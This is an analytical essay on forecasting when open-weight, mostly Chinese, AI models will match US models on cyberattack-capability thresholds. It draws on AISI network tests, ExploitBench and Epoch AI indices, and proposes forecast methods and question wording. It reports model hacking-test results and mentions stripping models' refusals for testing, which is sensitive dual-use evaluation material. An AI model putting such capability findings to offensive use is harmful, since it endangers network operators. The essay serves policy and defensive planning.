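Sentinel's forecasters later made a more precise forecast, apparently just before K3's launch. They gave a 73% chance that any Chinese model would score 160 or more on the ECI by March 2027, with individual estimates from 65% to 80%, according to a reader's comment under a Sentinel post. The reader wondered whether the group had become more pessimistic since April. Someone replied that the two forecasts were "pretty consistent".

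A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose the wait from 13 April follows a log-normal distribution, which suits events that cannot happen before a given day but may take much longer than expected. Sentinel's 90% range then runs from 34 to 777 days, and

median wait = √(34 × 777) ≈ 163 days
spread σ = ln(777 / 34) / 3.29 ≈ 0.95
chance by 1 March 2027 (322 days) = Φ(ln(322 / 163) / 0.95) ≈ 76%

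where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The average wait on this curve is about 255 days, which gives 24 December, close to the published date. The few very long waits pull the average up, so the forecasters' even-odds date would have been in late September. A reader who took 15 December as the even-odds date would have thought them slower than they were.

The exact shape of Sentinel's forecast is unknown, and the questions differ despite their similar probabilities. If Alibaba built a model that scored 160 but didn't release its weights, the ECI question would still resolve as yes. An equally strong open-weight model from Nvidia would count for the April question but not for the ECI question.

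The figure of 160 is itself imprecise, because GPT-5.5 Pro has scored both above and below it in different editions of Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between R1 and K3, or about one point a month. At that rate, a Chinese model would reach 160 in early October 2026 counting from K3's score of 157.3, or at the end of November counting from K3's preliminary score of 155.5.

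Both dates leave several months before the deadline, so 73% looks reasonable or a little low. The forecast is still unresolved because the September edition came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reply under the Sentinel post said chip supply was the factor most likely to break the trend. The US then restricted rented chips in November, which makes the warning more relevant to models that were still in training.

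Sentinel's forecasters did not expect such a model to cause an immediate disaster. A week after the April forecast, they gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would do more than $15 billion of damage by 20 April 2027. Sempere reports individual estimates from 5% to 25%. The question covers attacks whether or not the attackers use AI.

### "A matter of weeks"

On 18 July 2026, two days after K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the report "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Shen, Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks".

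The Artificial Analysis index supported Fedasiuk, showing a lag of five to seven weeks. But the ECI and the government hacking tests published later that month showed a larger gap. Fedasiuk was right that the lag was shrinking, since K3 had cut it from about seven months to about five, but he treated the most favourable measure as if it represented the overall lag.

He also measured the gap when it was close to its smallest. The backward-looking lag on the ECI was 133 days when K3 came out. If no other Chinese model had overtaken K3, the lag would have grown to 231 days by 22 October, the day before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

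By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag might widen to nine months, a forecast that had barely been tested. The lag cited in commentary had grown from weeks to nine months in about four months, though the measured lags had changed much less.

Announcements that the US-China gap has closed can also make open-weight models seem closer to the best private models than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed", but it also reports that the best private model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

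### Too few results to judge

Forecasters paid too little attention to Chinese and open-weight models before R1, and they have partly corrected this since. *AI 2027*, the State of AI Report and Sentinel all included Chinese or open-weight models in their forecasts. Few forecasters asked when people would be able to download a model that passed a named test. Sentinel's April question came closest, but it did not name a test.

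The State of AI Report's two predictions from 2025 are the only ones that have received a final grade, and the report graded both itself. If it had applied its stricter criteria to the leaderboard prediction, only one of the two would have counted as a hit. Neither prediction included a probability, so the results cannot show whether anyone's confidence was justified. Sentinel's ECI forecast gave a probability of 73% and will be more useful when it resolves in March 2027, although a single miss would not prove it was a bad forecast.

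## How to include these developers in a forecast

To predict the open-weight crossing date, a forecaster can start by listing every developer that might reach the threshold, regardless of its country or how little it publishes about safety. The forecaster then makes three estimates for each developer.

- C is the date on which its model reaches the threshold.
- R is the wait from that date until the developer publishes the weights.
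- T is the testing delay, from publication until someone reports a result that reveals the crossing.

The forecaster then combines them:

first crossing date = smallest C
open-weight crossing date = smallest C + R, among developers that publish
date the public learns of the open-weight crossing = smallest C + R + T, among published models that someone tests

Three invented developers show how this works.

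| Developer | C | R | C + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7 April 2026 | never publishes | none |
| Follower 1 | 1 September 2026 | 60 days | 31 October 2026 |
| Follower 2 | 10 October 2026 | 10 days | 20 October 2026 |

The leader sets the first crossing date. Follower 2 sets the open-weight crossing date, even though Follower 1 had a capable model more than a month earlier. If testing takes 30 days, the public learns of the crossing on 19 November.

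Outsiders rarely know C exactly, because developers use their models privately before announcing them. The announcement date is a reasonable substitute if the lags are also measured from announcements. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before the public heard of it, so adding a lag measured from announcements to the date staff got the model would predict the open-weight crossing six weeks too early.

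C can also fall between releases. AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that a later version of an existing model can change AISI's estimate of the frontier as much as a new release.

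T varies a lot. It was about eight months for R1 but about minus four days for Kimi K3, because government testers had access to K3 before Moonshot published the weights. Private models have testing delays too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra met its Critical threshold.

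### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a US model crosses a cyber threshold in April 2026. Mythos Preview is the obvious model for this example, since AISI found that it succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The forecaster considers three possible lags until an open-weight model matches it: 4 months with a probability of 0.3, 7 months with 0.4 and 9 months with 0.3. The lags include the short wait for the weights. The mean is

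0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.7 months

The forecaster also gives a 0.8 chance that anyone publishes such weights at all. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the measured lags in general and cyberattack ability and to Moonshot's record of publishing its models.

An open-weight crossing within 7 months requires a lag of 4 or 7 months and a developer that publishes:

0.8 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.56

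If the chance of publication falls to 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The same multiplication gives the chance for other dates.

| Open-weight crossing by | Publication chance 0.8 | Publication chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (4 months) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| November 2026 (7 months) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| January 2027 (9 months) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the question were when the public would know, a one-month testing delay would make every date a month later. Someone preparing network defences should use the earlier dates, because an attacker does not have to wait for a published test.

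### How the example compares with the record

An open-weight model took about four months to meet the two cyberattack standards described earlier, which were completing "The Last Ones" once and building exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. The example forecast gave only a 24% chance of this happening so early.

Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability suggests a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, with a score that private models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so private models had reached its score by January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview.

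The most favourable result for Chinese models comes from A Security, an Israeli security company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company compared GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each model powered the same four-agent hacking system and looked for 14 flaws planted in a web application. V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, while GLM-5.3 and the best US model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86% per run.

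If the threshold were 90% on that test, V4.1 Flash would have been the first of the seven models to cross it, so the first crossing date and the open-weight crossing date would be the same. The formulas allow for this, unlike a forecast that always adds a lag to a US date. The evidence for such a crossing is thin, however, because the gap between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14 and the company did not test any Anthropic models.

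In April 2026, the LessWrong post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* asked how long open models would take to match Mythos's cyber skills. Its author thought the answer would show whether open models were really six to nine months behind or whether benchmarks overstated their abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued that open-weight models keep up well on prominent benchmarks but not in the varied work that the best private models handle reliably. The results so far fit that view fairly well, because open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview sooner on exploit tests than in reliability over a long attack.

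The example can't be scored as a forecast, because its numbers became available only after some of these results. Even a real forecast of 56% would gain little support from a single success.

### Developers share the same risks

With several developers, the forecaster needs the chance that at least one of them crosses and publishes by a given date. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the developers' separate chances, and the developers are independent, it is

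1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Five developers with a 0.3 chance each give

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If the five companies always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.3. The separate estimates are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who studied each company carefully but ignored what they have in common could still be wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

Chinese developers have much in common. Most need Nvidia chips, several have allegedly trained on answers from the same US models, and they learn from one another's published methods. They are also subject to the same government's rules. In October 2026 China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules covered the weights of general-purpose models, every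 Chinese developer's chance of publishing a strong hacking model could fall at the same time.

A practical way to handle this is to imagine a few possible situations, estimate the developers' chances in each, and average the results. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions will be good, with chips available and publication allowed, or bad. Each of the five developers has a 0.5 chance in good conditions and a 0.1 chance in bad ones, so its overall chance is still 0.3. If the developers are independent once the conditions are known, then

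good conditions: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
bad conditions: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41
average: (0.97 + 0.41) / 2 ≈ 0.69

The answer of 0.69 is well below 0.83 but more than twice 0.3. The forecaster can also watch conditions, since news that they had turned bad would lower the chance to 0.41.

Adding another Chinese developer to such a list changes the forecast less than adding a US company that publishes strong models, such as Nvidia. The US company could still publish if Beijing restricted open weights, and US export controls would not cut off its chips. But it might also be cautious about publishing a model that is good at hacking, so its chance of publishing is not fully independent of the Chinese developers' chances.

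### Changing the inputs

Restrictions on chips mainly affect C. By the rough formula given earlier, losing all foreign rented chips would delay the average Chinese developer by a little over two months, but the forecaster should estimate the delay for each developer separately. The delay should start small, because the November rule on rented chips could not slow models that had already finished training.

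Defences against distillation also affect C, but by no more than the time copying saves, and by less if another US company's model is easier to copy. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness at building exploits. If so, K3's developers copied general skills more successfully than hacking skills, and better defences might lengthen the cyber lag more than the general one. But GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits within weeks, so a forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on that explanation.

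If a US company keeps a model secret, the first crossing may be earlier than outsiders know, so the forecaster should give the smallest C a range instead of a single date. Keeping a model private can also slow followers, because they can't train on its answers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few large technology companies. Open-weight models soon matched some of its abilities anyway, so the restriction slowed followers modestly at most.

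Second-hand figures from another test also suggest that limiting access to a model may not preserve much of a lead. In simulated company networks run by the testing company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

Recent lags already reflect years of chip controls and whatever distillation was going on, so adjusting for these effects again would count them twice. Only a change in the restrictions justifies a new adjustment. The restrictions can also interact, since a developer with fewer chips has more to gain from distillation.

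The table shows how the example changes if all three lags grow by two months, to 6, 9 and 11 months, if the chance of publication falls, or if both happen.

| Change to the example | Chance within 7 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Lags two months longer | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Publication chance 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A longer lag matters a lot for the 7-month forecast but not at all for the 12-month one. Publication matters for both and is the only thing that matters in the long run. Someone who wants to know whether people will ever be able to download such a model should therefore focus mostly on developers' incentives and Chinese policy.

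The same method works for a threshold that open-weight models may not have crossed yet, such as AISI's Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. If the count starts on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the example's original numbers give a 24% chance that an open-weight model crosses the threshold by January 2027, 56% by April and 80% by June. With both changes, the chances are 15% by March, 35% by June and 50% by August.

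The lower figures seem more sensible for Zero Energy because the restrictions are now tighter and Moonshot has begun to remove cyber data from its models. But Moonshot says it aims only to avoid extending the "absolute frontier", so an open-weight model that matched Astra after US companies had moved further ahead might not violate that aim.

### When a developer publishes no safety tests

A developer's silence is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger, because a company may also publish nothing about a weak model. The forecaster should estimate C from whatever is known, such as the model's general ability, and use a wider range.

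Suppose a developer's general ability suggests a lag of 7 months. If independent testers have also measured the relevant dangerous ability, the forecaster might use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Without such tests, the standard deviation might be 4 months.

| Chance that the model has crossed within | With direct tests | Without direct tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2% | 23% |
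| 7 months | 50% | 50% |
| 10 months | 98% | 77% |

Missing evidence widens the distribution, making both early and late crossings more likely, so it can raise or lower the forecast depending on the date. The wider distribution also gives a 4% chance of a negative lag, which would mean the developer had crossed first without anyone else knowing.

For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the lag in general ability and the lag on short hacking tasks differed by two or three months. Errors of that size seem normal when a forecaster uses general ability to predict cyber ability, so the forecast range should be wider by about that much. Nobody has published a similar comparison for biological weapons, so the range there should be wider still.

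Even after the weights are out, a lack of reported crossings does not prove that there were none. In the original example, the chance of a crossing within 7 months was 0.56. Suppose 7 months pass without a report, and testers would have found and reported a crossing by then 60% of the time. The chance that one has happened is

0.56 × 0.4 / (0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44) ≈ 0.34

If nobody was testing, it would still be 0.56. A forecaster should therefore track which models have taken a relevant test, because a list of reported crossings doesn't distinguish untested models from models that failed.

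### How to word the questions

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on what happened. The AI Digest survey's questions about danger could be resolved only from OpenAI's reports, and Sentinel's question about "Mythos-level" models had no agreed test for that level. A few rules would avoid both problems.

1. Name the test and the score. A question about "The Last Ones" should state how many attempts must succeed and how many tokens the model may use.
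2. Count any developer in any country. Include published models that someone else has trained further.
3. Require weights that people can actually download. Before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, as Maier put it, "open-weight" described only an intention.
4. Accept results from several independent bodies, such as AISI, CAISI or a university group that publishes its methods. A developer's own report can count as evidence, but the question should not depend on it, and should say whose result decides if the testers disagree.
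5. Specify the conditions, including whether testers should switch off a private model's outside safeguards and remove an open-weight model's refusals.
6. Separate the date of the crossing from the date of the report. If the weights come out before the deadline, a test published some months later should still count.
7. Say what happens if nobody tests the leading models. The question should then have no result, because resolving it as "no" would treat missing evidence as safety.
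8. If the question uses an index, name the edition, because a revision could change the answer.

A question that follows these rules might read: "By 30 June 2027, will anyone publish the weights of a model that solves AISI's Zero Energy network in at least 5 of 10 attempts, once its refusals are removed and it is given the token limit AISI used for Astra? Results from AISI, CAISI or another independent group with access to the network count if they appear by 31 December 2027. If no model qualifies and nobody tests any of the three open-weight models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's cyber index at the deadline, the question has no result."

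Few groups can run AISI's network, so a question worded this way would depend heavily on one government's willingness to test and publish. A public benchmark such as ExploitBench is easier for others to repeat, but developers can also train for it. Asking one question of each kind would protect the forecast against both problems better than trying to find a perfect test.

It also helps to ask the same question without requiring that the weights be published. The difference between the two answers shows how much preparation time the forecaster expects defenders to have.

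### A short record with large jumps

The record of lags may be too short to support the probabilities this method needs. The earlier comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index contains only eight US records that Chinese models later matched. Chinese models matched four of these within 7 months, which suggests a probability of 0.5 instead of the 0.7 used in the example. With a 0.8 chance of publication, the chance of an open-weight crossing within 7 months would be 0.40 instead of 0.56.

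Four out of eight is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84% (95% confidence interval). Even this range is too narrow, because the eight matches involve only six different Chinese models.

Trends in the lag are even less certain. The anonymous website Citizen Hacker measures how long open-weight models take to match private ones at seven scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its trend line falls from 440 days to 106 in roughly two years. If the lag kept shrinking by the same proportion, it would be about 26 days after another two years. But the site's main method for projecting future scores uses only five or six data points, and the eight matches on Epoch AI's index show no steady fall. Government estimates have narrowed more modestly. AISI put the general gap at four to eight months in late 2025, citing outside data, and later measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber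 capabilities.

The objection is a good reason to use wider distributions, but not to leave followers out, because leaving them out also relies on an assumption about the lag, namely that it is too long to matter. A forecaster could widen the example as follows, using Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months as the longest lag.

| Lag | Original probability | Wider probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0.1 |
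| 4 months | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 7 months | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 9 months | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 14 months | 0 | 0.2 |

The chance of an open-weight crossing within 7 months falls from 56% to 48%. The chance within 9 months falls further, from 80% to 64%, because some of the probability has moved to the 14-month lag. The shortest lag also adds an 8% chance of a crossing within two months, which had no chance of happening in the original example.

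Another objection, that an average hides sudden jumps such as R1, is correct for forecasts that use only the average. In the example, adding the average lag of 6.7 months to 7 April 2026 gives a date in late October, but none of the three possible lags ends then. A defender who planned for October would have a 24% chance of facing the model in August, which the full distribution would show.

Warning signs also come before some jumps, as DeepSeek's previews came before R1. K3.1 Pro is an example of how quickly a developer can improve an existing model with further training. When a developer publishes a large new model that has had little reinforcement learning, a forecaster should move some probability to the shorter lags, because the developer or anyone else with enough chips could improve it quickly.

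US models also make sudden gains. GLM-5.3 repeated part of the gains US models had made in April 2026, but Astra's success on Zero Energy then opened a new gap at a higher level. The forecaster should start a new calculation for each new threshold and keep the old ones, because an open-weight model that falls further behind the frontier can still cross a threshold that US models crossed months ago.
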